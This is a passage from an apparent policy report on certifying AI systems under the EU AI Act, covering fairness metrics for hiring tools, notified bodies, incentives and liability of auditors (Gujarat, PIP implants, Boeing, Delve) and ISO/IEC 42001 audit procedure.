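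They began by rebuilding the installation's original model, which its developers no longer maintained. The rebuilt version chose the right emotion out of four in 54 per cent of cases. Tests showed that its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, when guessing among four emotions would give 25. The existing documentation reported accuracy but not confidence. The training images also had no labels for sex, race or age, so nobody could have checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

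Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added images, and used software to label the people in them. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent. The model was right for 70 per cent of female and 66 per cent of male faces, and the largest gap between racial groups was about 8 percentage points. They concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects.

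The trial makes a good case for testing, since the assessors found a fault that they had missed in the documents. The pass is less convincing:

- **The threshold:** the minimum accuracy was 60 per cent, and the paper gives no reason for that number.
- **The population:** accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46 per cent, well below the minimum. The assessors left this as it was because they couldn't find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require a solution before certification.
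- **The operating conditions:** accuracy on blurred images was 55 per cent. The assessors accepted this because the operator of an installation can control the camera. Someone who installed the same model in a badly lit shop could not rely on that.
- **The metric:** the assessors treated higher confidence as an improvement. If the reported figure is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, because it is right less often than its confidence implies. A calibration check would have caught this.

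Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed their own system, so the result lacks the independence of a third party's certificate. They also note that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity. Compliance with the AI Act would also require a quality management system, monitoring after sale and the formal conformity assessment. For a commercial product, that assessment would currently need a notified body, because emotion recognition is one of the Act's biometric uses.

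### Fairness measures that conflict

A criterion for fairness needs the same five elements as one for accuracy, but the metric is harder to choose. The AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but *Standardised bias?* points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to the standards bodies. Buscemi and colleagues' scheme includes a check that the provider applies fairness metrics to protected groups, but it doesn't specify which metrics, so the provider could use whichever makes its tool look best.

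Reasonable metrics can give conflicting results even when the tool works well. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. The tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
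| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 4 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% |

The first two percentages are the same for both groups. The third shows that an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The last is the selection rate, and group B's is 0.4 times group A's. New York City requires auditors to calculate this ratio, which it calls the "impact ratio".

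Better engineering can't remove the conflict. If r is the share of qualified people selected, v the share of selected people who are qualified, and p the share of the group that is qualified, then

false positive rate = r × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

With r and v both at 0.8, the first two factors multiply to 0.2. The last factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their rates must be 20 and 5 per cent respectively. The rates can be equal only if both groups contain the same share of qualified people or the tool never selects an unqualified one. The provider could raise group B's rate to 20 per cent by selecting 16 unqualified people alongside the 16 qualified ones, but then only half of those selected from group B would be qualified.

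A certifier can check any of these measures once someone has chosen it. The choice depends on whom each mistake harms and how badly. A qualified applicant whom the tool overlooks loses the chance of a job, which is worse than an unqualified applicant wasting an afternoon on an interview. For hiring, this favours equal treatment of qualified applicants, the first percentage in the table. If the tool predicted which defendants will reoffend, a false positive could deprive someone of their freedom, so equal false positive rates would matter much more.

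Even in hiring, the argument depends on the accuracy of the figures of 50 and 20 per cent, which come from recruiters' judgements of the CVs. If the recruiters undervalued people from group B, more than 20 per cent of its members are qualified, and the tool could pass while repeating that prejudice. People who distrust those judgements therefore have a reason to prefer equal selection rates, which don't depend on them.

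Providers may also game any published measure. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes systems that satisfy a specified metric at the expense of the goal behind it. For example, if a system must shortlist men and women at equal rates, its provider could meet the criterion by adding women at random, without making the system any better at recognising qualified women. A second criterion, on the share of qualified women shortlisted, would make this harder.

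### Who chooses the thresholds

Critics of the European standards bodies think private organisations should not be making such choices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation, because most providers would find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the law themselves. Even ordinary safety standards contain value judgements about acceptable risk, but the AI Act goes further. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

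Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw a legal problem, because EU law limits how far the Commission can delegate rule-making to private bodies, and a standard full of value judgements is hard to present as purely technical. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted this kind of delegation in general, but *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* questions whether it protects citizens enough here, because the effects of choosing an AI metric can be harder to predict than those of other technical choices. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, similarly argues that the Act risks relying too much on private governance.

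Outsiders can see little of the work of the committee that drafts the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate on them, and participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, except where official minutes include it. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert. The Commission cited a survey by the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Without a public list of affiliations, outsiders cannot check that figure or find out who argued for a particular threshold.

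Consumer groups and the European Trade Union Confederation, which might speak for job applicants, take part in the committee with some EU funding, and anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. But most experts in research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. A trade union volunteer is at a disadvantage against an engineer whose employer pays for them to attend every meeting.

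Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees this work. The decision was mixed, although the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, suggests a victory for the critics. According to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how.

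The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court did not decide whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This is a fair point about drafts, since the standards bodies earn money from selling standards. It is a weak reason to withhold affiliations, because someone who knows which companies attended a meeting still has to get the standard to use it.

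The Commission also defends the role of industry, arguing that turning law into specifications takes technical knowledge that AI companies have, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude those companies. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have little basis for comparing those proofs.

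Bisconti and Galisai propose dealing with the problem of thresholds by writing standards in two layers. A general standard would define families of tests, procedures and the form of the evidence, but no numerical thresholds. A profile for each sector would set those, because tolerable error rates differ between sectors. For example, a hiring profile could refer to the general test for accuracy and require that a tool find at least 80 per cent of qualified applicants in every age group. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

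Sector profiles would bring in people who know the field, and they are clearly better than a single threshold for every use of AI. But they don't resolve the objection about legitimacy. If the committee for the hiring profile consisted mainly of software companies and large employers, it would still be deciding a matter of public policy in private.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards leave the hardest ethical choices open. Under "ethical disclosure by default", a standard would require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with the legitimacy to decide would use that information locally. The provider of the hiring tool might have to publish every percentage in the table above, and an employer could then agree with its staff representatives on which measure to equalise. This disclosure would help buyers and regulators whatever else the law required.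 But it is risky as a substitute for thresholds, because the employer would dominate the negotiation and rejected applicants would have no part in it.

It would be better for standards bodies to write the test methods and for a public authority to choose the fairness measure and minimum thresholds for each sector after an open consultation. The European Commission could set the measure and thresholds through common specifications, its substitute for harmonised standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

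## Choosing and supervising certifiers

A certifier can have a clear criterion and still report a false result. Suppose a hiring tool must shortlist at least 80 per cent of qualified applicants in every age group, but shortlists only 74 per cent of those over fifty. If the certifier reports 81 per cent, the employer won't know the figure is false unless somebody repeats the test. Governments can make false reports less likely by regulating who may certify, who chooses and pays the certifier, who checks its work, and what it owes if it is wrong.

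### Who may certify

Under the AI Act, a national authority designates certifiers as notified bodies. A notified body must have competent staff and liability insurance, and must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors. It may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. For example, a firm that helped the stadium company write the technical file for its face recognition system could not then assess that file.

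Under the EU AI Act, a certifier may assess only the types of AI system for which the authority has designated it. Its application for designation must use the codes for system types listed in *Annex XIV*, which the July 2026 amendment added.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each product law |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
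| AIH 0101 to 0401 | Technologies, such as rule-based systems, machine learning on text or images, generative AI, and AI agents |

A body assessing the stadium's system would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. These codes classify systems by use and technology, so a body could hold both and still know little about testing for discrimination. The annex has no code for hiring tools, because providers assess those tools themselves. If the Commission used its power to require notified bodies to assess hiring tools, the EU would also have to add a code and wait for certifiers to qualify under it.

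In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess all three kinds of biometric system in the annex. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported the company's claim to be the first organisation officially authorised to do so. The accreditation can support an application to become a notified body, but only designation gives a body the legal power to issue certificates under the Act. The Netherlands could not yet designate anyone, because the law naming its authorities was still a draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

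The institute's overview of 17 June 2026 doesn't give the number of notified bodies designated under the Act, but it suggests why there were probably few. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority, which designates and supervises certifiers, and a market surveillance authority. More than ten months later, only 9 of the 27 had named both. Germany, France and the Netherlands were still working on draft laws. The Commission's public database of notified bodies, NANDO, lists each body with its scope, so a provider that needs one should check there rather than rely on a certifier's press release.

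A shortage of certifiers can delay the full effect of stricter rules for years, as happened with medical devices in the EU. The stricter rules, which have applied since 2021, required every notified body to qualify again, while manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. The certifiers couldn't keep up, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices from 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028. This let products stay on sale for years longer under certificates issued to the older, weaker standard. AI could add to the delays. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that must approve these bodies for AI-enabled devices. The July amendment gives existing medical-device bodies only temporary relief.

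### Who picks and pays the certifier

The provider usually chooses and pays its certifier. Frontier developers likewise choose the outside assessors they embed in their companies. Suppose one certifier fails three hiring tools in ten and another, for the same fee, fails one in ten. A provider that doubts its tool will go to the lenient one, and the strict certifier will lose business until it relaxes its standards. Under the AI Act, notified bodies tell each other which certificates they have refused. This makes it harder for a provider to try a second body after a refusal, but the provider can still start with the most lenient one.

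*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

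Under the scheme's existing safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably never took all the readings they reported.

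The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
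4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, which let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. These are the figures for particles in chimney gases:

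| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: readings above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: readings just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system were evidently inventing numbers that wouldn't attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new scheme.

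About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them remained above the limit. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, as the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was only slightly too high. Honest audits of hiring tools in New York City would put less pressure on employers, since the law there sets no penalty for a bad result.

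Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that step. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. The researchers put the gross cost per plant at about $1,300 and the benefit from lower pollution, very tentatively, at $7,300.

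A regulator could apply the same scheme to hiring tools by charging every provider a fee, assigning the certifiers, and paying a second laboratory to repeat one test in five. This would work only if two competent laboratories got nearly the same figure for the same tool, as they do for pollutants with a standard method of measurement. If the criterion left the metric or the test population unspecified, the regulator couldn't tell a lenient certifier from one that had made a different but reasonable choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to spend time learning about a client. AI systems take longer to understand than chimneys, so three years with one certifier might suit a complex AI product better than a new certifier every year.

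### Who checks the certifier's work

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The certification covered PIP's quality system and the implants' design file. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper, non-compliant gel, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* recounts. The implants also ruptured unusually often.

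According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. It therefore certified the procedures and the design without checking the contents of the implants that surgeons put into patients.

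France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), found instead that the auditors had been able to see accounts showing that PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. The EU court had taken its facts from a German case, which may explain the difference. Whichever court is right, the auditors could have exposed the fraud by comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it sold. The auditor of a hiring tool could make a similar comparison. If the provider released 14 versions in a year but its computing bills show only 5 runs of the bias test, the bills contradict its claim to test every release.

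The auditors had also noticed large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate. The Cour de cassation also criticised the TÜV Rheinland subsidiary that took part in the audits for becoming too close to the manufacturer.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft makers check compliance on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check every part itself. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

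The FAA certified the whole aircraft, but its engineers had not fully reviewed the final version of MCAS. An early safety assessment described software that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees without sending the FAA's certification engineers an updated assessment. A US House committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the agency.

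Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and by penalising managers who interfere with them. This seems better than ending delegation, which would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers. But delegation still depends on how well the agency can tell which parts are dangerous enough that it should check them itself. Dario Amodei's plan for frontier models, which is modelled on the FAA, would face the same problem, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for its developer.

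The third case concerns voluntary certificates and still rests largely on allegations. Delve, a US startup, sells software that helps companies obtain security attestations such as SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's security controls. In *Delve*, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026), who claimed to work for one of the startup's customers, accused it of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions, which the auditors then allegedly signed without checking. According to DeepDelver, the startup supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. If the allegations are true, nobody independent checked whether the customers' security controls existed.

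The strongest evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, down to the same grammatical errors. All 259 reports of the more demanding type, which covers how controls worked over a period, had the same auditor's conclusion with the same word missing. Auditors do use standard wording, so the repetition shows that the reports came from a common template, but not that the auditors skipped their tests. The price is another warning sign because, as in Gujarat, it is hard to see how it could pay for the work. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000, down from an opening offer of $15,000, for a SOC 2 report, certification to the security standard ISO 27001 and a promised 200 hours of penetration testing.

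Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS, it said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In April 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company. Delve's chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of press coverage by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The company removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits. It thereby acknowledged poor auditing but not fraud. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve intends to stay in business. An undated article by Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had started formal action.

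Routine supervision of the certifier didn't reveal any of the three problems. A product regulator uncovered the PIP fraud, two crashes exposed the fault in MCAS, and the allegations against Delve followed a leak. Supervisors could have compared Delve's reports if they had held copies. The public register California is creating only lists approved auditors, so it wouldn't reveal that hundreds of reports share the same missing word. If it also stored the full reports, a regulator could search them for copied text in minutes.

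### What a certifier owes when it is wrong

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have found the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required of a notified body.

In February 2017, the Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations, because its power to withdraw certificates would otherwise mean little. The Court also confirmed that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left national law to determine whether patients can sue them directly (Palmer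 and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year.

Claimants in France did better, but it took them ten years. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In January 2021 the appeal court in Versailles sided with the certifier. A month later, in another PIP case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held the company liable in May, but rejected many of the claims. TÜV Rheinland objected that the Paris decision contradicted the EU court's ruling.

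In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the certifier's liability, reasoning that the mismatch between gel purchases and production, and the repeated departures from the quality system, should have prompted an unannounced visit. It criticised the Paris judges for dating the duty to make one only from September 2006, since the gel figures had looked wrong well before then. It also allowed compensation for women and distributors outside the EU, because the CE mark had given them confidence too, and for the anxiety of women whose implants had not ruptured. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

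The EU court's reasoning probably extends to notified bodies under the AI Act. The Act also requires them to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer complies. If the certifier of the stadium's face recognition system received repeated complaints that it misidentified Black visitors, the certifier would probably have to act before the next scheduled audit. Since the directive in *Schmitt* left direct liability to national law, whether victims can claim compensation from the certifier might again depend on the country.

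Liability deters carelessness only if the chance of someone discovering a mistake is high enough. Suppose a proper test of a hiring tool costs a certifier €15,000 more than a superficial one, and the certifier would have to pay €500,000 in damages if someone discovered a bias it had missed. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the expected cost of carelessness is €5,000, so the superficial test is cheaper for the certifier. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is €25,000, so the proper test is cheaper. For hiring tools, the chance is probably closer to 1 per cent, because people seldom discover unfair rankings.

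### Combining the remedies

The main remedies address different weaknesses, and several of them fail when used alone.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | Why it may fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Register of certifiers | Work by unqualified or struck-off firms | A qualified firm can still write a false report |
| Rotation | A certifier growing too close to its client | The client can choose another lenient certifier |
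| Pooled payment and random assignment | Providers shopping for a lenient certifier | A certifier can take the fee and do little work |
| Random re-audits | False or careless results | They have little effect if nobody acts on them |
| Unannounced visits | Providers preparing a special display for the auditor | They may miss fraud if auditors look only at procedures |
| Liability | Negligence that causes visible harm | Victims may never learn of the harm, or may wait years for compensation |

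Gujarat's old system is good evidence against relying on rotation. Its three-year limit forced plants to change auditors, but the plants still chose and paid the next one. Rotation might have helped more at PIP, where the auditors seem to have grown close to the company. Rotation has greater drawbacks for AI, because each new certifier has to learn how the system works and the provider has to give another outside firm access to its secrets.

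Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least every five years for medical devices that go through a quality-system assessment. For a hiring tool that employers use through a website, an unannounced test may reveal more than a visit to the provider's office. A certifier could open an account as an ordinary employer would, submit a thousand CVs and compare the rankings with those from the official assessment. This would show whether the provider was selling the version it had submitted for certification.

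Random re-audits are the most useful addition for hiring tools, because they reveal errors that applicants can't see. If a second laboratory repeats 20 per cent of tests and recognises every false result, a certifier that falsifies ten reports has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.8^10). But Duflo and colleagues expect re-audits to give auditors weak incentives to report honestly where clients choose them, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A regulator should therefore either assign the certifiers itself or remove those whose results are repeatedly found to be too favourable.

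Both options require enough certifiers. Random assignment has no effect if only one body is qualified to assess a type of system, and an authority will hesitate to remove a careless body if that body's clients have no other certifier to use. A government that wants to supervise certifiers strictly should therefore have several in place before it makes certification compulsory.

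## Auditing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. To be certified, a company hires a certifier, whose auditors read the company's documents, interview its staff and sample its records. An auditor can confirm that the hiring tool's provider has a procedure for testing for bias and that the sampled test reports followed it. The auditor does not normally rerun the tests or judge whether the results are good enough for applicants.

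### What the standard requires

*The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide from the US certifier Schellman, sets out the requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. The right-hand column below gives evidence that the hiring tool's provider might offer for each clause.

| Clause | Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A document that names employers and applicants as affected parties and lists the products the system covers |
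| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy approved by the chief executive, and a named manager responsible for bias tests |
| 6 | Planning | An assessment of the risk that the tool overlooks qualified women, with a plan to control it |
| 7 | Support | Training records for the analysts who run the tests |
| 8 | Operation | A bias-test report for each release |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Shortlisting rates from customers, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
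| 10 | Improvement | A record of why somebody skipped a test and what the company changed afterwards |

According to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from a compliance firm, Clause 6 requires the company to work out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and which risks need action. The company must separately assess how the AI system could affect people and society. The two assessments can differ a lot for a hiring tool. Unfair rankings may look like a small risk to the provider because few applicants find out about them, even though they could seriously harm those applicants.

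The company then chooses controls, which are measures for reducing the risks. It must compare them with Annex A of the standard, which lists 38 controls in nine sections, according to Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*. These cover subjects such as AI policies, internal roles, data and impact assessment. A company need not adopt all of them, but IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that it must justify each inclusion or exclusion. It records these decisions in a statement of applicability. A provider that trained its own model and buys nothing from outside could reasonably exclude the controls on suppliers. The auditor should reject that exclusion if the tool runs on another company's language model.

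The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates, so the provider has to choose its own.

### Agreeing the scope

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the audit rules for all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, reproduces many of these rules clause by clause.

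The provider first proposes a scope for the certificate. Suppose it sells the ranking tool and also a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about the job. It could apply for a certificate that covers only the chatbot, which carries much less risk, and then describe itself as "ISO 42001 certified". The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system it covers, and that the certificate's wording is not misleading. But the provider is allowed to leave out a whole product, so an employer has to check that the scope names the ranking tool.

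Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the company will withhold any records as confidential, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the company grants access. If the provider of the hiring tool refused to show applicants' CVs, for example, an auditor could still check whether staff followed the bias-testing procedure, but would find it hard to assess how well they control the quality of the training data.

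### Two visits

The initial audit has two stages. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a large certifier's guide for its clients, describes stage 1 as a visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor checks whether the management system is complete enough on paper to be worth a full audit by reviewing the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the company's internal audits, and by interviewing senior managers. Someone at LRQA who did not take part in stage 1 reviews the result before LRQA confirms stage 2.

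In stage 2, the auditors find out whether the company does what its documents say. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. Suppose the provider's procedure requires an analyst to calculate shortlisting rates by sex before every release, and a manager to sign the report. If women's rate is below 0.8 times men's, the manager must record a reason for releasing the version anyway. The auditor might proceed as follows:

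1. Ask the analyst to explain the calculation and show where the results go.
2. Pick several releases and ask for the report on each.
3. Compare the date of each report with the release date, and check who signed it.
4. Find a report with a ratio below 0.8 and read the manager's reason.

If a report shows a ratio of 0.72 and the manager gave "customer deadline" as the reason, the provider has followed its procedure. A good auditor would question whether a procedure that accepts such a reason controls the risk at all, since the standard also requires the management system to be effective. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor must also determine whether the provider has achieved its own objectives. A ratio of 0.72 would count against a provider that had set an objective of 0.8 for every release, so the audit would be easier for a provider that had set no figure.

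Auditors do carry out some tests. LRQA's process includes "functional testing" of controls through representative samples. For example, an auditor could ask an engineer to try to release a version without a signed report, to see whether the release software blocks it. This would test the control, but not how the tool ranks women.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors examine only a sample of the records, and the audit report must include a disclaimer saying so. Suppose the provider released 40 versions in a year and skipped the bias test for 4 of them. An auditor who picks 8 releases at random has about a 39 per cent chance of missing all four. With 20 releases the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but the work takes more than twice as long.

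To check whether a provider tests its releases for bias, the auditor should sample from the log of software releases, which the provider keeps for other reasons, and look for the bias-test report that belongs to each sampled release. If the auditor samples from a folder of reports that the provider hands over, every release in the sample will have a report, because skipped tests leave nothing in the folder.

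The certifier also agrees the audit dates with the company in advance and names the auditors, and the company may object to any auditor for a valid reason. Staff can therefore tidy up the records before the visit. Inventing a year of dated entries in several connected systems is harder, and an auditor who compares the release log, the test reports and the computing bills has a fair chance of noticing the fabrication.

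### Nonconformities and the decision

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The auditor must cite the specific requirement and describe the evidence, but must not suggest a cause or a solution, since advice would make the auditor a consultant to the company. LRQA grades nonconformities as major or minor. A major one means that part of the management system is missing or has failed, or that there is significant doubt that the company can meet its policy, its objectives or the law. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet significantly damaged the system.

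If one of eight sampled releases had no bias report because the analyst was on holiday, the finding would probably be minor, but it would be major if nobody had run the test since March.

The grade determines what must happen before the company gets its certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected the problem and its cause. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to fix it. The provider could therefore receive its certificate while the holiday problem still exists.

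The auditors recommend a decision, but someone else at the certifier must make it. This protects against an auditor who has become friendly with the client. It protects less well against a certifier that wants to keep the client, because the decision-maker works for the same firm.

### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate runs for three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the renewal year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA, a certifier, normally visits every six months. Surveillance audits don't have to cover the whole management system, but they must review the organisation's internal audits, complaints, changes and the correction of earlier nonconformities. If the audit team finds nothing serious, its leader can keep the certificate in force without a second person's decision.

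In the third year, the certifier audits the whole system again and reviews its performance over the full cycle. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the audits.

People outside the company can also prompt an investigation. When someone complains about a certified company, the certifier has to consider whether the management system is working, and it may visit at short notice or unannounced. This could help a rejected applicant who suspects the hiring tool, but only if the applicant knows the provider's name and that a certificate exists. Anyone can ask a certifier for the status and scope of a particular certificate, though in exceptional cases the certifier may limit access at the certified company's request.

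### What auditors must know

Before ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier could follow the general rules without any specific standard for the skills an AI audit needs. ISO (2025) published the new standard in July 2025. According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of AI-related work;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
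- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the client's industry. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

These are modest requirements for judging a complex AI product. An auditor with one year of AI-related work would be able to recognise that the provider had left older applicants out of its bias tests, but perhaps not to find a subtle error in how the provider chose its test data. A technical expert can join the team to fill such gaps. For a transition period of up to two years after publication, team leaders can also count information security audits in place of AI management audits, so security specialists may lead the audits behind some early certificates.

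ISO/IEC 42006 also bars the certifier from selling the client advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from performing the client's internal audits under another name. The certifier must have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations, and the standard states that it is not product liability cover. The certifier's insurance is therefore unlikely to pay an applicant harmed by a biased ranking.

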